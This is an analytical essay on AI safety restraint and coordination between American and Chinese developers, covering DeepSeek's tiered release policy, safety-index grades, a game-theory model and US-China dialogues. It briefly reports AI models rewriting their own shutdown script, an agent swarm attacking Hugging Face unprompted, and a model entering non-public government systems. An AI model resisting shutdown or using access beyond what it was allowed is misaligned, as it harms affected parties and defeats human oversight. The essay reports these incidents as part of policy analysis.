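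Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area, so it would probably be L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then publish the weights after a standard assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though the model sometimes rewrites its own shutdown script. The standard assessment covers a model's tendencies, so it might detect this behavior. But because the tiers depend on capability, a less capable model would get less scrutiny even if its tendencies were worse.

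### When a rival raises the bar

Because a model's level depends on how it compares with rivals, a rival's release can also change that level. In the invented example, the new model is L2 for cyberattacks because it scores 70 and the best open-weight model scores 60. If another company releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the new model drops to L1. If an American company releases a closed model that scores 75 on manipulation, the new model drops from L3 to L2 in that category. In either case, DeepSeek has to do less before releasing the new model, even though it is as dangerous as before.

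Withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already download a stronger one. This argument is sensible, and it works best for misuse, where an attacker will choose the most capable tool available. It is much less convincing for loss of control, since a model that resists shutdown is an additional hazard wherever someone runs it, however many stronger models exist.

The argument also weakens as more developers adopt it. L1 models cannot raise the threshold, because they are by definition below the best open-weight model. But one L2 release, or one release by a company with no such policy, raises it for everyone. Developers can then release models up to the new level without a red-line analysis, and each can truthfully say that it added little to the danger.

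Fixed red lines would stop this drift if DeepSeek checked every model against them, but it requires the check only at L2 and L3. A rival's release can therefore decide whether a model is checked at all. The duty to consider cumulative risk may help, depending on how seriously the evaluators take it. A firmer solution would be to require a red-line analysis for any model above a set capability level, whatever other companies have released.

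Restraint by American developers has the opposite effect. DeepSeek's comparison includes only frontier models that customers can use through an API, so a model that Anthropic does not offer that way would presumably not count. The L3 threshold would then stay where it was, and DeepSeek would reach it sooner.

### Grades for both countries

The nearest thing to a common measure is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on absolute standards, using evidence up to 3 June. The index does not cover Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax. Its grades for the five American and three Chinese companies were:

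| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
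| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |

On the institute's numerical scale, where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. The gap between two American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is twice as large, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, ranked above xAI.

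All three Chinese companies failed on existential safety, as did Meta and xAI. They also failed on risk assessment, where no American company failed. Their failures on risk assessment are consistent with the SemiAnalysis count, since that domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who find flaws. Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta. In its previous edition, the institute credited Chinese law with giving companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators, through binding rules on labeling content and reporting incidents. But the panel criticized companies that also leave the larger dangers to the state, describing this as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

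Chinese companies could object that some indicators favour firms that take part in Western schemes. The information-sharing grade takes account of the Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice and the G7's reporting process, but the institute does not list the AIIA commitments among its indicators. That could lower a Chinese company's result in one domain by part of a grade, but it does not explain the three failures on risk assessment.

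A stronger objection is that the grade predates DeepSeek's safety policy. The F for safety frameworks was fair in June, when the company had none, but it published one exactly six months after evidence collection closed. Tests by Concordia AI should also count in its favour. How much the grade rises will depend on how the panel judges a framework that uses relative tiers and no numbers.

### Restraint, publicity and business

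Developers have good commercial reasons to keep their best weights private. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets any cloud company sell access to a model without paying DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent. Investors putting in that much will probably want revenue, and the L3 rule would hold back the models that customers would pay most for.

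The Chinese government's draft export controls of October 2026 give developers another reason to withhold weights. The rules would require companies to seek permission to send some models abroad but would not restrict API access, so a developer that keeps its weights and sells access would already comply. MiniMax's decision to offer M4's restricted capabilities only to domestic institutions would make sense under such rules even if the company had no safety concerns.

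Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship model closed is weak evidence of restraint, because a company with a large cloud business has a strong commercial reason to sell its best model rather than give it away. Z.ai accepted a short delay. Moonshot and MiniMax restricted what their own customers could do, which is harder to explain by the profit motive. Fear of the regulator might explain those restrictions just as well as concern about misuse. None of these companies is known to have abandoned a launch.

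Official media also see some value in Chinese restraint as an argument against American policy. Ma's article in the state-run Global Times quotes Liu Wei, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the new rules "a defining shift" and evidence that Chinese companies are responsible. The same article attacks Anthropic's chief executive for saying that the American industry should not pause unless China does. Other Chinese reporters are more sceptical. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify its safety margins and whether it will keep testing without guardrails.

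DeepSeek's policy is better evidence of restraint than simply closing its models would have been. The company could have stopped publishing weights without explaining itself, as others have. Instead, soon after an outside tester published embarrassing results about its model, it wrote down conditions that journalists and rivals can later hold it to. But DeepSeek has given up very little under the policy so far. If V4 Pro is L1, the strict rules do not yet apply to anything DeepSeek is known to have built. They will start to matter when one of its models catches up with the frontier in some dangerous skill. Investors will then be waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar.

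By then outsiders may also find it harder to check the models themselves. They can test open weights for as long as they like, but with a closed model they depend on the access the developer gives them. As Chinese developers withhold more, outsiders have to rely more on what the companies publish. In the years that SemiAnalysis reviewed, only one release in about a hundred came with a safety result at launch. DeepSeek now says that every new model will come with one, and its next release will be the first chance to check.

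## How foreign rivals affect a company's willingness to hold back

A developer that holds back for safety risks losing customers to rivals abroad that it cannot punish. American executives and officials often cite this risk as the reason the United States cannot slow down alone. Whether it is a good reason depends largely on how much a developer loses by holding back, which a simple model from game theory helps to work out.

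### A shared rule with a rival outside it

Suppose a few firms in one bloc agree on a safety rule, such as a delay before each release. In every period, each firm decides whether to keep the rule. If they all keep it, each earns a reward R. A firm that breaks the rule while the others keep it earns T, which is more than R because that firm reaches customers first. The others then abandon the rule for good, and from the next period every firm earns P, which is less than R.

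Firms care less about later income than about income now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. With δ = 0.5, a payoff in the next period counts for half as much as the same payoff today. Keeping the rule for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth T once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ). A firm does at least as well by keeping the rule if

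δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the invented values T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. If a foreign bloc ignores the rule and takes 2 per period from each firm that holds back, for instance by selling to customers who won't wait, R falls to 4. T and P stay the same because a firm that doesn't hold back loses nothing extra, so the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

| Loss to the foreign bloc | R | Lowest δ at which firms keep the rule |
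|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 2 | None below 1, so the rule fails |

In the last row, a firm earns no more by keeping the rule than it would if nobody kept it, so patience no longer gives it a reason to comply. The change can be abrupt, since firms with a δ of 0.8 would keep the rule at a loss of 2 and abandon it at a loss of 3.

Foreign competition weakens the rule only when a firm loses extra business because it holds back. If the foreign bloc took 2 from every firm, careful or not, the three payoffs would fall to 8, 4 and 0, and the threshold would return to 0.5. A cheap Chinese model that takes sales from every American developer therefore leaves the incentive to keep a safety rule roughly where it was. A Chinese model that does something careful American developers refuse to offer weakens that incentive more, even if it sells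 less.

How quickly firms notice a breach also matters. If a firm cheats undetected for two periods, it earns T twice, and the condition applies to δ² instead of δ. The threshold for δ then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 without the foreign bloc, and from 0.75 to about 0.87 with it.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not account for the size of a lead. American models are roughly six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so American developers could slow down for a while before a Chinese company overtook them. If the lead is eight months, and American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead will be gone after 16 months. In that time the Chinese will have made 16 months' worth of progress and the Americans eight, which gives the Americans eight extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more slowly but gain the same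 eight months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because a slower frontier would then slow them as well.

Accidents can make firms more or less willing to hold back. If a race without rules led to accidents that reduced every firm's payoff by 2 per period, P would fall to 0, and the threshold with the foreign bloc present would drop from 0.75 to 0.6. But if the foreign bloc caused the accidents, firms that kept the rule would suffer too, and R would fall along with P.

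Governments can change the payoffs directly. A fine of 3 for breaking the rule would lower T to 7 and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6, without help from abroad. A government can also make restraint less profitable, for example by giving its contracts to whichever company is fastest.

The formula also assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. ABC News reports that President Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins". If companies believe this, they expect a last round, after which nobody can punish a cheat, and the promise of future cooperation loses much of its value. Developers who think self-improving AI is near may also expect a last round.

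### The conditional clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have clauses in their safety frameworks that let them relax their own rules if competitors do not follow similar ones.

OpenAI's provision on rivals is the most specific. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework says OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area of dangerous capability if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a system with such capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

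Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the 2025 revisions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company can hold off on them without being prompted by a particular release, and the passage does not require it to tell the public.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind a model's capabilities, with narrow exceptions for what others did. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what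 it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the unilateral pause. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the "weakest protections would set the pace". It still undertakes to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, so the commitment applies mainly when a delay would least harm its competitive position.

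None of the current clauses mentions China or treats foreign rivals differently from domestic ones. xAI, which received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as DeepSeek could. This counts against the view that Chinese competition prevents American developers from making firm promises, since the clauses would be useful to them even if China had no AI industry. The remedy does differ, because Congress could remove the domestic reason for using a clause by holding xAI and Google to the same rules, but it could not hold Alibaba to them.

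One company's use of its clause can also give another company grounds to use its own. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 10, OpenAI's score 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind could then point to OpenAI as evidence that the field has not adopted similar protocols. The least careful developer, in either country, would have lowered the standard for all of them, much as a rival's release can lower the tier of a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's condition about overall risk offers some protection against this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

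### Amodei's plan and its reception

The dispute over slowing down became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was persuaded because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

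The plan had three steps, which he did not expect to happen strictly in order. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In the game, the evaluators would make breaches quicker to notice, and an understanding with China would reduce what careful firms lose to outsiders.

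Amodei did not want to rely on China's consent. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. He also wanted it to act against chip smugglers and limit China's remote use of foreign data centres. He thought such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and Global Times quoted this against him in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay.

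Beijing rejected Amodei's essay within two days. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and measures against it in the same essay.

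*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whether or not China slows down, they give it no reason to agree. They would be a bargaining tool only if Washington offered to lift them. The case for them is that they lengthen the American lead without needing China's consent.

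Some of the disagreement is about who sets the terms. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't jeopardise after years of catching up, and considers China "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms. Although Beijing rejected the plan, in the week after the essay it released a new version of its safety governance framework that covers autonomous agents, cyber risks from frontier models and AI that improves itself. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

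Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax", and ABC News reports his view that more regulation could let China eclipse the United States. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Beijing objected instead that the plan would hold China back. The two objections concern different parts of the plan, because export controls would hurt Chinese developers and slower American progress would help them.

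Trump's opposition was less complete in practice. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came after the September essay, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Outside evaluators may have been easier to accept than a limit on speed because they do not slow a company down much.

### How much time a lead can buy

In the November essay, Amodei described pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 6 December he added that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. He called the chances of a global pause that included China "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026)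 reports that the pause would have to be verifiable.

He rejected a pause one week and offered to join one the next. A verified pause in both countries would remove one of his main reasons for rejecting it, the worry about authoritarian states, but his other reason, that a pause delays the benefits of AI, would remain.

He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China with export controls and better security, and that China would slow its own AI development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. *"美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (정, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against distillation and international talks on limiting military uses of AI, such as lethal biological weapons. It is hard to know how likely China is to slow down. Beijing regulates AI that might threaten its authority, but its latest Five-Year Plan makes adopting AI a main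 strategy for development.

Amodei hopes to gain at least an extra year or two for safety research. By the arithmetic above, a lead of six to nine months is too short for that if Chinese developers keep their pace. Anthropic has argued that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be about enough. The company therefore treats export controls as part of a safety plan, but this makes the plan depend on controls that have so far only slowed Chinese developers.

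Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two of slowdown would be enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

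They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year of extra work would make advanced AI safe, a longer lead is worth having and an agreement with China is a bonus. If it would take ten years, no lead is long enough, and measures that antagonise China endanger an agreement, which is then the only workable solution. Neither can show how long the work will take, but Lifland's plan has the advantage of not depending on the work being quick. Its weakness is that Beijing might see a pause meant as a signal only as a chance to catch up.

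### The training delays of November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they delayed some training in 2026, which would not be expected if competition prevented any company from holding back alone. 刘 reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. The article does not say when the pause happened or how long it lasted, so it is difficult to tell how much OpenAI lost by it.

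Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

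Chinese developers did not have to promise anything in return. Apparently American ones didn't either, though they were better placed to benefit because Google and OpenAI were closer behind Anthropic than any Chinese developer was. A company afraid of losing ground had more to fear from domestic rivals than from Chinese ones, since six weeks is between a sixth and a quarter of the American lead over China but could be all of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

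The delays disprove the strict form of the claim, but they are much weaker evidence that a company could hold back for long. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, so it turned no customers away in those six weeks, and any lost business will come later if its next model is late. Lifland also estimates, using a model of how AI speeds up AI research, that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

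Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. Under generous assumptions, Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the individual numbers, because all the estimates come from the same model. It suggests that the 14-day wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment, would have more effect than the step that made the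 headlines.

Restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice when candidates told them so. Pressure on the whole industry had grown as models appeared to evade human instructions, and a company that acts early may have more influence on the laws that follow. In the game, such benefits, like DuPont's reputation among chemical companies, raise R and offset some of what a careful firm loses to rivals. They are probably enough to make up for holding back for six weeks, but there is no evidence yet that they would be enough for a year.

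### The charge of self-interest

The most detailed version of the Chinese case against Amodei is in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Amodei's essay had appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by going public, and Zhang suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. The case also includes the argument that a company expecting to slow down would not buy as much computing power as Anthropic had, in deals that included $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

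Global Times is a state-run paper, and Beijing has an obvious interest in discrediting anyone who asks for tighter chip controls, but Americans made much the same charge. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself even if Amodei's concern was genuine. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported much of the plan but objected that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence so it can set an example on safety, encourages others to race too.

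Part of the charge is now out of date. Anthropic had not slowed its own work in September, as the Wall Street Journal also noted, but it did so slightly in November. It announced the delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in its stock market flotation, so the delay cannot have been a way to sell the shares. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic waited until it had the money. A company can also buy computing power while slowing down, since safety research and serving customers need chips too, but those uses would hardly require more than $100 billion of it.

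Because motives are hard to establish, it is more useful to ask which companies each measure would burden. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argues that mandatory tests and audits would slow competitors more than the leaders, because large companies can absorb the cost. This is plausible for small developers but much less so for Alibaba or Tencent. The waiting period, by contrast, would fall mainly on whoever is ahead, currently Anthropic and its American rivals, because it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than before.

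The charge is strongest on export controls. They bind only Chinese companies, they protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Amodei would keep them even if China agreed to slow down. His reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has a lead and other ways to restrain China. The argument is coherent for an American audience because it answers the objection that slowing down would let China win, but in Beijing it sounds like an admission. After Amodei's December statement, Liu Wei, the Beijing academic who had praised Chinese companies' new restrictions, told Ma that such talk applies "zero-sum logic" to a risk that everyone shares. Amodei needs to promise a lasting lead to win support for restraint in Washington, but that promise makes it harder for China to join.

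## Where companies from the two countries meet, and where they do not

Companies need somewhere to meet to hold one another to rules. Such a forum would have to set rules that its members accept, share incident reports, review members' behavior and penalize those that break the rules. INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, did most of this, but only for operators in one country.

American and Chinese developers have some shared forums, despite the common claim that they have none. Companies from both countries signed the Seoul commitments, and business people from both attend a regular dialogue on relations between the two countries. But signing the same document or attending the same meetings does not amount to self-regulation, so it matters what each body does.

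### Who could join the Frontier Model Forum

The American bloc's main organization is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Membership* still listed only those six in mid-2025. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum says its tasks are identifying good safety practice, advancing safety research and sharing information, mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

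An applicant to the Forum must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on ordinary benchmarks or in tests of dangerous capabilities. It made the definition broader than the state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

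Leading Chinese developers would probably pass this test. To pass in December 2026, a model has to outperform those in wide use by December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154 on Epoch AI's scale. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which would put it near 168 now. A Chinese model six to nine months behind would score 7 to 10.5 points lower, or about 157 to 161, which is at least three points above Gemini 3 Pro.

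A model can lose this status quickly. If it is eight months behind at release, it qualifies for only about four months, because by then a better American model has been out for a year. A Chinese developer would therefore need to release new models fairly often to keep qualifying, though the Forum asks about a company's ability to build frontier models and might still accept one whose latest model had fallen behind. A model can also qualify through its dangerous capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the leading American models on cybersecurity tasks, so it might count as frontier even if its general scores were too low.

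Fewer Chinese developers would meet the Forum's safety requirements. A member must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations. Z.ai and MiniMax have delayed or restricted models, but neither has published a safety framework. DeepSeek had already paid for an outside test when it published its release policy in December 2026, and since then it has had a plausible case that it meets the requirements.

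None of the published criteria mentions nationality, but to join the Forum, DeepSeek would presumably need the approval of companies that are using it to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

### Sharing information about distillation

The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its publications list includes a February 2026 progress report on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Some of what members share is clearly about safety. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Anthropic and the American nuclear security agency jointly developed filters against nuclear misuse, and other developers receive the method through the Forum.

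In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun to share information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts by Chinese competitors that violate their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the arrangement and called it a rare collaboration. Rivals have a reason to cooperate on this because a developer that spreads its requests across several companies' models may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, and the pattern becomes visible only when they compare records.

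American officials estimate that unauthorized Chinese copying of American models causes billions of dollars in lost revenue a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Any such estimate depends on how many users of cheap Chinese models would otherwise have paid for American ones, which nobody can observe.

The dispute became more political in September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the accusation groundless. Outsiders can't easily check whether it is true, since most of the evidence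 would be in the American companies' records.

The Forum's members have shown that competitors can share sensitive information quickly when they all lose money from the same behaviour. They have less reason to share it as quickly when one of their own has a safety lapse. The arrangement also makes a Chinese application awkward, because DeepSeek, the Chinese developer with the best claim to meet the written criteria, would be joining a body whose members exchange evidence about companies like it. The Forum could handle safety incidents in a separate group that did not deal with distillation, but the same companies would belong to both groups.

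### Meetings that include both sides

China's own bodies do not bring companies from the two countries together. The AIIA's pledge has only Chinese signatories, and CnAISDA has no big commercial developer among its founders.

The AI summits came closest to a shared forum, because companies from both countries signed the same text in Seoul. But the signatories did not set up a secretariat or a schedule of meetings, so there was no body to ask why several of them missed the deadline for a safety framework.

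A newer pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is less inclusive. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, so the call does not yet cover the American companies as a group, let alone those of both countries.

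Shanghai's annual World AI Conference draws companies and researchers from many countries, but it is more a trade fair and political stage than a place for settling rules. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time in the event's nine years. Graylin and colleagues found some interest in cooperation there, and several people they spoke to volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

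The day before the conference opened, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. Its members are states, so a company such as Google could take part only through a government, and no major Western democracy has joined. So far its programme is mostly capacity building, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Graylin and colleagues suspect that China wants the organisation to set standards before the United Nations can, but advise Western governments to seek observer status and take part in its technical work on evaluation.

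Scientists have reached more substantive agreements than companies have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in Britain in 2023 and have brought together senior researchers from China and the West, among them Andrew Yao and the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants sign as individuals, so their statements do not commit their employers.

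The regular dialogue that includes business people is what diplomats call Track 1.5, halfway between official diplomacy and private exchange. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the dialogue's third round took place in Beijing in August 2026 and was to cover political trust, trade and AI. Participants included the Asia Society, an American non-profit. With such a broad agenda, they can have spent only a little time on AI safety.

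American executives have also taken the subject to the United Nations, where Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for shared rules in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to check each other and a global alert system. Altman wanted fast, shared reports of incidents. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that his staff had tried to use closed American models against the swarm of OpenAI agents, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they defended themselves with an open Chinese model. This is one of the few known cases in which a developer in one country unintentionally helped contain an incident caused by a developer in the other.

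### The channel between the governments

The two governments held one formal dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on chips. The Asia Society believes the American team also lacked people with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and formal talks on AI risks then stopped.

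Talks resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University notes that trade negotiators were the main coordinators on AI for both sides. Their frequent meetings help keep talks going, but their role also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and chip sales.

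Business leaders travelled with Trump. The White House's initial list had 16. According to Fudan University, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, boarded the presidential plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. Huang also attended the September summit. Nvidia has a lot at stake in export controls, but joining a presidential delegation does not mean taking part in the talks on AI safety.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to hold a continuing dialogue and to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree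 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes beside the American one, still says "AI".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. China's public summary did not mention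 testing before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he calls one of the trip's main achievements in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions an exchange on testing. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that nine days later the two governments had still not explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

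Companies have no announced role in either the dialogue or the incident channel, which Lim and Kok name as a key gap. The omission is odd because companies build the models and will usually be the first to know that something has gone wrong. Suppose Moonshot discovers a trick that makes both its own model and Anthropic's ignore their safeguards. To warn Anthropic through the official channel, Moonshot would have to tell a Chinese ministry. If the ministry decided the problem was serious enough, it would contact the American government, which would then have to find an agency able to pass the warning on. At any point, an official could hold back the warning so that an intelligence service could use the trick.

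It is also unclear whether many real incidents would qualify. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. This harmed neither the United States nor China, but a Chinese developer training similar agents would have good reason to want the details.

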